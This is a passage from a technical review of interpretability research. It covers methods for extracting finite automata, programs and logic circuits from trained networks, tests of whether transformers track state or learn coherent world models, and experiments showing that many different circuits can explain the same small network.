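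Some failures involved noise. For the difference between two absolute values, the hidden states lay almost on a grid, but a few entries in the lookup table were wrong, so no simple formula fitted. In other tasks, such as finding the most frequent number so far, the network stored information in continuous variables, which violated MIPS's assumption that the network is a finite-state machine. Among the tasks that required a running total modulo some number, MIPS solved modulo 3 but none of modulo 4 through 8.

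An integer grid can also describe some networks that a list of states cannot. For example, MIPS extracted a program that keeps a running total, which has no upper limit. A DFA would need a separate state for every possible total, but the program needs only one variable and one addition.

### Replacing an attention network with logic

The networks in MIPS are small and recurrent. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (Li, Fan and colleagues, preliminary paper dated November 2026) converts two complete pretrained transformers, DistilGPT2 (six blocks of layers) and BERT-base (twelve), into logic. Both had learned to sort tweets into four emotions.

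In each block of a transformer, attention compares every token (a word or part of a word) with the others and combines information from those that match best. The comparison multiplies two activations that both change with the input, so a table of fixed weights cannot replace it. Li and colleagues give each token one of a limited number of states and translate each state into a short code. A small table contains an integer score for every pair of codes. The circuit selects the tokens whose scores are close to the highest and counts how many are in each state. If-then rules use these counts to determine the token's next state. In the last block, each condition that holds adds a whole number of votes for or against each emotion.

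They replace the blocks one at a time, starting with the last, so that they can merge states that the logic above treats alike, much as a minimisation algorithm would. After each replacement, they retrain the remaining neural blocks to work with the new logic. They use only training tweets that the original network classified correctly, because a small circuit would otherwise use part of its capacity for copying the network's mistakes.

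In a second version of the circuit, learned rules select the tokens, so there are no scores to compare. Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier that only counts the word pieces in a tweet. The table gives each model's accuracy and the share of test tweets on which it agrees with the original network:

| Model | DistilGPT2: accuracy | DistilGPT2: agreement | BERT: accuracy | BERT: agreement |
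|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.7% | 100% | 77.8% | 100% |
| Circuit with scores | 66.5% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 71.1% |
| Circuit with rules only | 57.4% | 59.7% | 63.7% | 64.2% |
| Word counts | 64.0% | 65.3% | 64.0% | 65.0% |

The DistilGPT2 circuit with scores agrees with the network on seven tweets in ten, only about four percentage points more than the word counts do. The rules-only version agrees less often than the word counts for both networks. The circuits with scores have a clearer advantage on tweets from other tasks, where the DistilGPT2 circuit agrees with the network on 62 per cent of tweets, compared with 43 per cent for the word counts.

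The circuits are also large. The paper reports their size in literals, which are single conditions such as "this head selects a token in state 5" or its negation, but not the number of rules. The DistilGPT2 circuit with scores has 240,439 literals, which would take about 67 hours to read at one per second. Only 12,006 belong to the rules that move tokens between states, and almost all the rest are in the tables that produce codes and scores. The BERT circuit is about twice as large.

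A single decision is easier to follow. For the tweet "So exhausted I could cry" with a crying emoji, 73 conditions held in the last block, and the circuit chose sadness. The strongest evidence was that attention had selected the emoji, whose state depended on "cry" and "exhausted". But the states have no names, so a reader has to guess what each one means from its members. One state, for example, contains "cry", "miss" and the beginning of "depression".

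Because of the retraining, the circuit also does not describe the original network. When logic replaced one to three blocks, the combined DistilGPT2 model was slightly more accurate than the original, at 75.2 to 75.7 per cent, but its agreement with the original fell to between 82 and 91 per cent. This difference matters less for the engineering purpose that Kolen allowed. Li and colleagues estimate that a programmable chip could run the DistilGPT2 circuit in one to two microseconds per tweet, compared with 0.9 milliseconds for the network on a fast graphics card.

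### Discrete states found and discrete states imposed

All of these methods return discrete states, whether or not the network has them. Treating the hidden states as discrete is justified if they form tight clusters with wide gaps between them. The exact position of the boundaries then hardly matters, and extraction should give the same minimal DFA for a range of values of q. If each small change in q gives a different DFA, the states probably come from the grid rather than the network.

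A more direct test is to replace each hidden state with its discrete code and check, before any retraining, whether the network still behaves the same way. In Koul and colleagues' scores before fine-tuning, the Pong agent dropped only from 21 to 20 and the Bowling agent lost nothing, so their hidden states already worked almost like a finite set. The Breakout agent fell from 773 to at most 85. Retraining raised its score to around 400, so the final machine describes, in large part, the retrained agent and not the original. DOLCE and Li and colleagues' circuits have discrete states by design, so finding them there is not evidence about ordinary networks.

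Clusters also have to remain separate on inputs much longer than those in training. In the neuron with w = 3, a stored 0 and a stored 1 start far apart, so a researcher who looked only at the first two or three steps would see two clear clusters. The addition network's four clusters also come from numbers of limited length. The Dafny proof covers sums of any length, but only for the Python program. Whether the network still keeps track of the carry after a thousand digits depends on whether its feedback pushes the hidden state back towards the centre of a cluster at each step. Researchers can check this by running the network on longer numbers.

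## Testing whether transformers that behave like an automaton compute like one

Most of the methods in the last section look for automaton states in the hidden state of a recurrent network. A transformer carries no such state from token to token, because it processes all its input tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Researchers can still recover a finite-state machine from its outputs by querying it, but they need other tests to find out whether the transformer computes like one.

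### Compression and distinction

Researchers often test whether a transformer has learned the rules of a game or the streets of a city by checking whether its next move is legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use a simple game to show that a program can do well on this test without tracking the state of the game. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full, choosing any column that still has room. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. It cannot make an illegal move until the grid holds at least 1,000 discs, enough to fill a column.

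They therefore proposed two tests, based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, that compare longer continuations and require the true automaton. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same street corner with the same destination. The model should allow the same continuations after both. They sample 30 continuations from the model after one history, and the pair passes only if the model also gives every token in all 30 a probability above 1 per cent after the other history. The score, called compression precision, is the average share of pairs that pass.

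The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states, so some continuations are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model allows after the correct history but not the other. Precision is the share of differences in the model's behaviour that correspond to real differences between the states. Neither this test nor the compression test is enough alone. The random disc-dropping program behaves the same after every history, so it passes every compression test but has a recall of zero.

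### Taxi routes and Othello games

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave the start, the destination and then the turns, such as "north" or "south-east". An automaton for this task needs a state for every combination of current intersection and destination, which makes about 21 million. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks:

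| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection readable from activations | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models almost always chose a legal turn (the first column is rounded), and the first model found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. Their compression scores were much worse. The random-walk model's compression score was 100 per cent when the researchers looked only one turn ahead, but 50 per cent on full continuations.

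The researchers then drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes, adding a false street only where a route did not fit the true map. The resulting map included a street labelled "north-west" that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross their neighbours. When they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, it was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model had not learned a coherent street map.

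They also forced the models to take detours. When a program replaced 10 per cent of the turns with the legal turn that the model rated lowest, only 6 per cent of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were valid. For the random-walk model, 51 per cent of the routes were valid even when the program replaced 75 per cent of the turns.

Two existing transformers that predict moves in the board game Othello differed even more. The one trained on championship games had a compression precision of 0.00, meaning that it treated the two openings differently in practically every pair that led to the same board. The one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. Part of this gap may come from the data. In a championship game, the order of the opening moves may be a clue to who is playing and what they will do next, so treating two routes to the same board differently could improve predictions.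 However, this does not explain illegal moves. When random legal moves replaced 10 per cent of the models' own, 5 per cent of the championship model's games were valid, compared with 97 per cent for the other model.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the language models of the time on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but its compression precision was only 0.21.

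### An accurate map behind the illegal turns

The taxi result became a standard example of a model that predicts well without understanding its domain. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's activations and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they found a direction in activation space that identified the intersection with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

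To test whether the model uses these directions, they overwrote the taxi's position with that of an intersection next to the destination. If the model used the new position, its next turn should lead to the destination. It did in at least one situation for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test. In another experiment, they inserted the direction for an intersection, fed in a turn, and measured which other direction grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. The network therefore contains a largely accurate map and uses it.

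Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to errors about where the taxi is on this map. The model stores more than 4,500 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, so their directions overlap. The signal for the current position weakens when a ride has already been long and its destination is still far away. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at another intersection whose direction overlaps with that of the current one. Training contained almost no such situations, because training rides started about 9 moves from their destination, compared with a median of 32 in the test. Removing the noise from the position signal reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of error.

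They found the same cause behind the low compression score. In all 146 pairs of histories they inspected, they could read the correct shared intersection from the activations after both histories, although 94 of these pairs failed the test. When they moved the destination further away for the same histories, which makes the continuations longer, compression precision fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The score therefore depended heavily on the difficulty of the continuations. The strict rule for passing also lowers the score, since about half of all pairs would fail if each of the 30 continuations had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of failing.

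Vafa and colleagues define recovering an automaton only in terms of a model's outputs, and by that definition the model still has not recovered the street network. But an incoherent map reconstructed from a model's outputs is not evidence that the model's internal map is incoherent.

### Composing transitions in parallel

Conversely, a transformer's outputs can match an automaton's even when the network does not follow the automaton's steps. If a transformer updated the state once per layer, it could follow only as many steps as it has layers. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can handle many more steps by combining transitions before it has computed the states between them.

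Suppose three objects start in the order ABC. The move F swaps the first two objects, and L swaps the last two. For the moves F, L, F, F, L, F, L, F, an automaton goes through the orders BAC, BCA, CBA, BCA, BAC, ABC, ACB and CAB. A transformer can instead combine the moves in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on:

| Layer | Groups of moves | What each group does to ABC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | FL, FF, LF, LF | BCA, ABC, CAB, CAB |
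| 2 | FLFF, LFLF | BCA, BCA |
| 3 | FLFFLFLF | CAB |

For example, LF brings the last object to the front, whatever the starting order. Doing this twice moves the first object to the end, which is the second result in layer 2. The first four moves also move the first object to the end, and doing that twice turns ABC into CAB. The final answer is correct, although the orders after the third, fifth, sixth and seventh moves never appear in the calculation.

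Eight moves take three layers, and 1,024 moves take ten. The same method works for every finite-state machine, because each input symbol defines a function from current states to next states, and we can combine these functions the way we combine moves. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the number of steps.

Some automata allow even shallower shortcuts. To decide whether a string has an even number of 1s, a single layer can count all the 1s at once with attention and then look up whether the count is even. For a class of automata called solvable, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. A 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes breaks these automata down into counters that wrap around to zero and simple memory units, and one transformer layer can simulate either kind of part. An automaton that tracks the permutations of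 five objects is not solvable. If two classes of circuits are different, as complexity theorists believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, a reasonable width and limited numerical precision can simulate this automaton on arbitrarily long inputs.

These results concern what transformers can represent, so Liu and colleagues also tested what they learn. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on sequences of 100 symbols from 19 different automata. For every automaton, the best model predicted the states of new sequences with more than 99 per cent accuracy. These models could not have updated the state one step at a time, because they had at most 16 layers for 100 steps. Some attention patterns matched the constructions in the proofs, but the researchers did not establish which shortcut each network had learned.

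### Two mechanisms for the same task

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) investigated whether language models that track permutations compute like an automaton. They trained models, mostly Pythia with 160 million parameters, on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. After each permutation, the model had to give the current order, so the smallest automaton for the task has 6 states for three objects and 120 for five.

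Their main experiment was an intervention. They recorded the model's activations on one sequence, changed the first permutation, and ran the model again. During the second run, they restored the original activations of the first few tokens at one layer. If the model then gave the original answer, the restored activations contained the information about the first permutation that the later layers needed.

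In the eight-move example, restoring the first token is enough before layer 1. After layer 1, the first move has been combined with the second, so we have to restore the first two tokens. After layer 2 we have to restore four, and after layer 3 all eight. The number of tokens we have to restore should therefore double with each layer if the model combines moves in groups, but grow by only one if it works step by step.

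Li and colleagues found the doubling pattern with both three and five objects, and no evidence of step-by-step updates. Some models appeared to use only the grouping method, while others first determined whether the sequence amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, then used the grouping method to find the exact order. With three objects, this parity narrows the six possible orders to three.

In models of the second type, restoring tokens at a middle layer recovered part of the original answer but not its parity. Linear classifiers could decode the parity from early layers. These models also had attention heads that concentrated on odd permutations. In one such model for three objects, the strongest head did so at 90 per cent of the tested sequence lengths, compared with 3 per cent for the strongest head in a model of the first type.

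Both types of model were accurate up to about the length of the training sequences, after which their accuracy fell sharply. The models that used only grouping usually stayed accurate for longer. The other type still got the parity right at lengths where it got the full order wrong, so part of the mechanism still worked after the rest had failed.

The mechanism a model learned depended partly on chance. Runs that differed only in the order of the training data could produce different mechanisms, and GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models usually learned the grouping method if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the parity method otherwise. Models that were first trained to predict parity went on to learn the parity method. Li and colleagues caution that their tests check only for signs each mechanism must show, so the real computations may be more complicated.

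If we applied L* to both types of model with short sequences of three objects, it would return the same correct six-state machine. Yet the experiments found no component in either type that takes the current order and the next permutation and produces the next order. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the correspondence between transformers and finite automata as functional rather than structural. The difference matters when editing the model. An engineer can change one transition in an automaton by redirecting one arrow, but in a network that combines moves in groups, they would have to change every group that contains the move.

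A similar pattern appears in tasks closer to ordinary language. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied how language models track boxes whose contents change. The models computed the contents of the relevant box at the last token, rather than processing the changes one after another across layers or building up a complete description of all the boxes as the text went on. The paper links this to several kinds of mistake.

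The taxi model comes closer to tracking a state. Beckmann and colleagues found that it estimates its current position from its estimates for several recent moves. Erasing those earlier estimates made the current position harder to read from the activations, but erasing the past moves themselves did not. Each time the model builds an estimate from earlier ones, it uses at least one of its 48 layers, so on a ride of 99 moves it must sometimes skip over several moves at once.

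### Automaton states in a chain of thought

A transformer that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, can use its own text as memory. If it writes down the state after each move, it can work out the next state from just the last written state and the next move. According to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that a transformer can recognise every regular language if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input.

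In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) examined small transformers trained to work in this way. They used three automata with 60 states each, including one for the even permutations of five objects. They swapped activations between prompts and found that the transition depended mainly on neurons in the late layers. They could assign 90 per cent of the neurons in the last layer each to a particular state. Each of these neurons became active mostly when the last written state and the next move led to its state.

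Zhang and colleagues also report compression and distinction scores close to 1, but they redefined both measures. Their compression score is the overlap between the sets of neurons active for two prompts that lead to the same next state, and their distinction score is the lack of overlap for prompts that lead to different states. These scores can't be compared with the taxi models' scores, which measured whether outputs agreed over long continuations. A network could score well on the redefined measures at each step and still make errors that add up over a long sequence.

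Stronger evidence came when the researchers replaced the last written state with a wrong one, and the model's accuracy on the next state fell to 1.7 per cent. Errors in earlier written states made almost no difference. A finite-state machine would behave the same way. In this case the automaton describes the computation as well as the outputs, with the text as the memory and the late layers as the transition table.

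This did not make the models reliable on long inputs. After training on sequences of up to 20 moves, a model got 99 per cent of sequences right at length 20, 87 per cent at length 22, 24 per cent at length 24 and none at length 30. An LSTM got all of them right. The transition rule is the same at step 25 as at step 5, so the model may have had trouble finding the next move in the input, although Zhang and colleagues did not establish the cause. This explanation is consistent with earlier results from Liu and colleagues, whose transformers, trained on simpler automata, stayed accurate on longer sequences when they output intermediate states and their attention favoured recent tokens.

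### When the automaton stops predicting the network

Someone who only wants to predict a transformer's outputs may argue that the mechanism does not matter, because a six-state machine that gives the same answers is a correct summary of the model and is easier to use than millions of weights. This is a good argument when the inputs are similar to those in training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the true automaton would have correctly predicted the best models' outputs more than 99 per cent of the time.

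The summary fails when the network relies on a quantity that the automaton does not contain. One example, from the first section, is a network that decides parity by adding up all the 1s. Liu and colleagues' transformers appear to have learned the same kind of counting. They were trained on strings that were about half 1s, and their accuracy fell when the proportion changed, because the counts were then unfamiliar. Their accuracy also fell on longer strings. The two-state automaton for parity gives no reason to expect either error. Shifting the position numbers during training, so that the model had seen every position used in the test, reduced the drop in accuracy on longer strings but did not eliminate it.

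Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, explain why ordinary training permits such solutions. Attention can look up any earlier token, so a transformer does not have to condense the past into a single state. They added a second training objective, which is to predict the model's next hidden state from its current hidden state and the next token. They prove that if training fully succeeds, the hidden state contains all the information about the past that matters for predicting the future. The proof does not show that the hidden state discards everything else, so two histories that lead to the same automaton state could still have different hidden states. In their experiments, however, the models formed more compact representations and generalised better.

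*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turns permutation tasks into records of running code, in which print statements occasionally reveal the state, so that models can be trained by next-token prediction, as language models normally are. Recurrent networks with linear updates learned the task if their design allowed them to track states, but transformers still failed.

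Language models that reason in text can now follow an automaton for much longer than the small models in these experiments. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* tested ten models on documents that describe 1,000 room swaps. Three solved all five documents by reasoning alone, while five solved at most one. According to the paper, language models usually read a single event correctly but make mistakes when they have to combine many. The rules were the same for all ten models, so predicting their answers from the correct automaton would have worked on every document for three models and on at most one document for each of five others.

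## Counting the circuits that explain one small neural network

In the permutation experiments, researchers used interventions to decide between mechanisms they already had in mind, but did not check how many other explanations would pass the same tests. Such a check is hardly possible in a transformer, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, carried it out on networks with a handful of neurons. They trained each network on a simple Boolean function, such as exclusive-or (XOR), and went through the candidate explanations one by one. Although they could read every weight and overwrite every activation, the usual tests almost never narrowed the candidates to one.

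### Circuits, mappings and interchange interventions

Here, an explanation states which algorithm a network runs and where it runs. A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. A mapping translates activations into the values of the algorithm's variables, for example "an activation above 0.3 means that both inputs are off".

A researcher can start with the circuit and test it with the rest of the network removed. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full network's. If the error is zero, the researcher tries to interpret each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate. An interpretation is consistent if translating a neuron's activation into a logical value always gives the same result as applying its gate to the translated values of the neurons before it.

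The alternative is to start with a formula and look for neurons that carry its intermediate values. Researchers test this with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input and record a neuron's activation, then run it on a second input while overwriting that neuron's activation with the recorded value. They make the same swap in the formula and compare its output with the network's. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the two outputs agree.

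Suppose the formula is "A or B, but not both", and a certain neuron is supposed to carry "A or B". We record its activation on the input 01, where "A or B" is true, and insert it while the network runs on 00, where "A or B" is false. "Not both" is already true on 00, so the network's output should change from 0 to 1. Two on/off inputs have four possible settings, which give 16 ordered pairs of a setting to record from and a setting to run on. A perfect score means that the network's output matches the formula's for all 16 pairs.

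### One network trained on XOR

The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Its 18 connections allow up to 2^18 = 262,144 sub-networks. Of these, 85 computed XOR without error, and they averaged about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Méloux and colleagues also started from formulas, trying only two candidates by hand. Both aligned perfectly with the network, in 159 places altogether.

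A second network of the same shape has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 readings. One of the smaller circuits, which has 24 readings, shows how such numbers arise. The activation of its first neuron is above 0.321 when both inputs are off, below −0.003 when both are on, and in between when only one is on. A reading has to turn these three levels into two values. With a cut at 0.321, the neuron stands for "neither", and with a cut at −0.003, it stands for "not both". A second neuron has the same three levels. To compute XOR, the circuit needs one neuron to stand for "not both" and the other for "neither". Either neuron can take either role, and half of the 24 readings use each assignment.

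Other readings differ only in situations that never occur. In one reading, two second-layer neurons, P and Q, are never both off, so the output neuron may compute either "not P" or "Q and not P". These disagree only when P and Q are both off, a case equivalent to an unobserved row in a truth table.

For this network, Méloux and colleagues also tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a fixed depth. Four aligned perfectly, in 12 places altogether, but these four differ little. "A or B, and not both" is the same calculation as "not (both or neither)", with on and off exchanged in the intermediate steps. The other two formulas are a similar pair that only adds a redundant check that at least one input is on. The interventions therefore nearly identified the algorithm, but they did not identify its location. "A or B" could be in either of two neurons, and someone who wanted to edit that step would have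 to know which.

### Larger networks and more tasks

The researchers repeated the search on many networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer. Among the networks with at least one explanation, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of formula placements rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30 per cent of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one formula placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

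Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations for each gate, presumably because the network had less unused capacity. The decline stopped at about four gates. Noise in the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

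One larger network, with 784 inputs, learned to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Combining any one of these with all the earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the network has at least that many. However, the last layers were as small as the networks described above, and nobody could count the alternative circuits in the earlier layers.

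### Why full access does not give one answer

When thousands of gene networks fit the same data, they predict different results for some experiment that nobody has done yet. Méloux and colleagues could run every experiment on their networks, so they had no missing data of this kind. It was still unclear which simplified description should count as the explanation, and the two tests are too weak to settle this. Circuit error tests whether a circuit is sufficient by itself, whatever the rest of the network does. Interchange interventions test only the neurons that the formula assigns a role.

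Suppose two neurons, P and Q, both copy input A, and the output is on if either of them is on. A circuit through P alone has no error, and the same is true of a circuit through Q alone. The two circuits are the same size, so we cannot choose between them by preferring smaller circuits. If we intervene by switching off only P while A is on, the output stays on, so P cannot be the whole mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls such cases overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions for them. The paper distinguishes them from underspecification, where many models fit the same data and restricting the allowed models helps.

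### Different circuits in pretrained language models

The same ambiguity appears in real language models, although nobody can list all their circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". They found one circuit for this task, then searched for a second while penalising reuse of the first one's connections. The two circuits use 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and both gave the right name every time. They share only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random selections of those sizes would share. Twenty circuits found this way had only 11 connections in common.

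This test was lenient because a circuit only had to rate the right name above the other name in the sentence. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues also required circuits to match GPT-2's probabilities for all possible next words. The two least similar circuits then overlapped by 34 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under the lenient test. Part of the ambiguity therefore comes from the test's leniency.

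Circuits with different connections may still work in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with common words also helped with rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 per cent of their performance. The researchers conclude that the extraction program picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

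Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that this holds generally. He varied seven extraction settings, such as how to replace removed components and how to score a circuit, using only options from published software. For GPT-2 and the task with the two names, 7,561 combinations of settings produced a circuit. The most common conclusion was that many components in the early layers produce the behaviour, and the second most common was that a few components in the late layers do. Even among circuits of equal size, two analyses disagreed about the layers 27 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The circuits also agreed in function hardly more than expected by chance. Both results may be right, because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the extraction method fixed. However, Mahale tested only one model and one task.

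### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

The company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". This doesn't show whether the model needs all 18 or whether removing other neurons would have the same effect. Yavuz (2026) investigated these questions in smaller models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, using groups of 12 neurons, few enough to test all 4,096 subsets.

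His questions need two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" He took the activations of 12 selected neurons from the first step, "Who is the main character?", and inserted them while the model answered the full question. A model flips if it then prefers the intermediate answer, "Simba", to the correct one, "Scar". Inserting the activations of 12 random neurons never caused a flip.

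| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped questions where two subsets without a common neuron each suffice | Size of smallest sufficient subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 | 1–6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 | 1–8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 1–7 |

Alternatives were more common when the model's confidence was low. Yavuz measured confidence as the margin by which the model's score for the correct answer exceeded its score for the intermediate one. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the link needs to be tested on new data.

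The limit of 12 neurons may partly explain this. A confident model usually needs more changes before its answer flips, and two separate subsets have to fit within the 12. For the *Lion King* question, Llama needed at least eight neurons, so a second separate subset could not fit. Neurons outside the group might still have worked, so finding no alternatives in this test is not evidence of a unique circuit.

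In another experiment, two ways of switching neurons off gave different results. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its margin by 27 per cent, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so the model apparently relied on them as a constant, and zeroing removed this constant rather than information about a particular capital. On two-step questions in Qwen3-1.7B, however, giving neurons selected by zeroing their activations from other questions did about as much damage as setting them to zero.

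### Accepting any explanation that works

One response is to stop looking for a single correct explanation and accept every explanation that helps people predict and control the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model built to answer a stated set of questions, including questions about interventions. Researchers would also state which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure errors. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly holds that the evidence supports a class of explanations rather than a single true one.

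This approach is reasonable if the stated questions cover the intended use. Any of the 85 circuits is enough to predict the XOR network's output on its usual inputs, but editing the network requires an explanation that also predicts the effects of the edit. The approach works less well when the goal is to produce the explanation itself. Mahale is concerned about the technical documentation that the EU requires for high-risk AI systems, where one analyst might attribute a decision to the early layers and another to the late ones. Reporting the whole class of explanations would at least reveal the disagreement.

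### Stricter tests and formal proofs

Another response is to set stricter criteria for explanations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest explanation is enough, since it is hard to justify rejecting a completely different one for having one more neuron. They suggest either requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give causal grounds for whatever it leaves out, or combining several kinds of test. *Position* (2026) recommends that researchers state the assumptions behind their interventions, for example that the chosen components include every causal pathway and that the intervention does not activate a dormant one.

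In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace tests on sample inputs with proofs. They join the network to a copy reduced to the circuit and give both the same input. A neural-network verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs, must prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for every input in a continuous region around given images. They remove one component at a time and keep each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

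They compared the resulting circuits with circuits that had passed the same tolerance on samples:

| Image set | Sample-tested circuits that held in the whole region | Time per sample-tested circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

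The proved circuits needed only about one to three more components on average. A second kind of proof allows the removed components to take any values that inputs from a given region can produce. Its result therefore does not depend on a single choice of replacement values, which caused the disagreement in Yavuz's experiment.

Such a proof establishes that a circuit is faithful within the region, but not that it is the only faithful one. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network whose output is the exclusive-or of six nodes:

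| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ xor x₂ | x₁ xor x₂ | 0 |

The full network computes x₂. Node 1 computes it alone, and nodes 2 and 4 compute it together. The network has two on/off inputs, so checking all four input combinations proves that both circuits are correct. The circuits share no nodes, and neither contains a smaller correct circuit. Node 1 is the only smallest circuit here, but the earlier example with P and Q has two. In Méloux and colleagues' networks trained without noise, an average of 52 circuits met the zero-error criterion.

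A proof also doesn't establish what the neurons in a circuit represent, or how the circuit behaves outside the region. For now, verifiers are limited to networks far smaller than current language models.

### Training networks that consist of logic gates

A third response is to build networks whose logic is known from the start. MIPS extracts a program from a network after training. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) instead presents MACCHIATO, a method that learns a logical formula first and then translates it into a network. Given some rows of a truth table, MACCHIATO estimates how often flipping each input would change the output, selects the few most influential inputs, and finds a compact formula for them. It then applies the same procedure to the remaining errors and combines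 the formulas by exclusive-or.

Suppose the true rule is "(a xor b) xor (c and d)", and each formula may use two inputs. Flipping either a or b always changes the output, while flipping either c or d changes it half the time. MACCHIATO therefore starts with the inputs a and b. Given enough data, it finds "a xor b", which is correct in three quarters of cases. That formula is wrong exactly when c and d are both on, so the second formula is "c and d".

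The method then replaces each gate with a small group of ReLU neurons that computes it exactly. A ReLU outputs its input if that input is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a xor b equals ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) when a and b are 0 or 1. The user knows which group implements each gate, although a single neuron may not have a meaning of its own.

This provides one explanation that is correct by construction, but other circuits or readings might still pass Méloux and colleagues' tests on the same network. We prefer the original formula because we know how the network was made, but someone who receives only the finished weights doesn't know this. The formula may also be wrong on truth-table rows that were not given to MACCHIATO. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove a bound on the error, but only if each stage depends on few inputs and those inputs can be identified from the data. In their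 experiments on synthetic Boolean tasks, MACCHIATO was more accurate than ordinary training in several settings with little data, and less accurate in others.

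## How the dynamics of trained networks differ from those of biological networks

Solvers for gene networks can work with sparse data because they assume that genes are roughly on or off, that each has few regulators, that the rules take simple forms, and that cell types correspond to attractors. A researcher who applies such a solver to a trained network keeps these assumptions, and if one is false for that network, the solver may return a wrong answer or none. Using these solvers on trained networks looks natural because the two kinds of model share an origin. According to *Attraction Basins as Gauges of Robustness against Boundary Conditions*, McCulloch and Pitts introduced networks of threshold units to describe neurons, and researchers also use them to model gene regulation.

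### Components that are on or off

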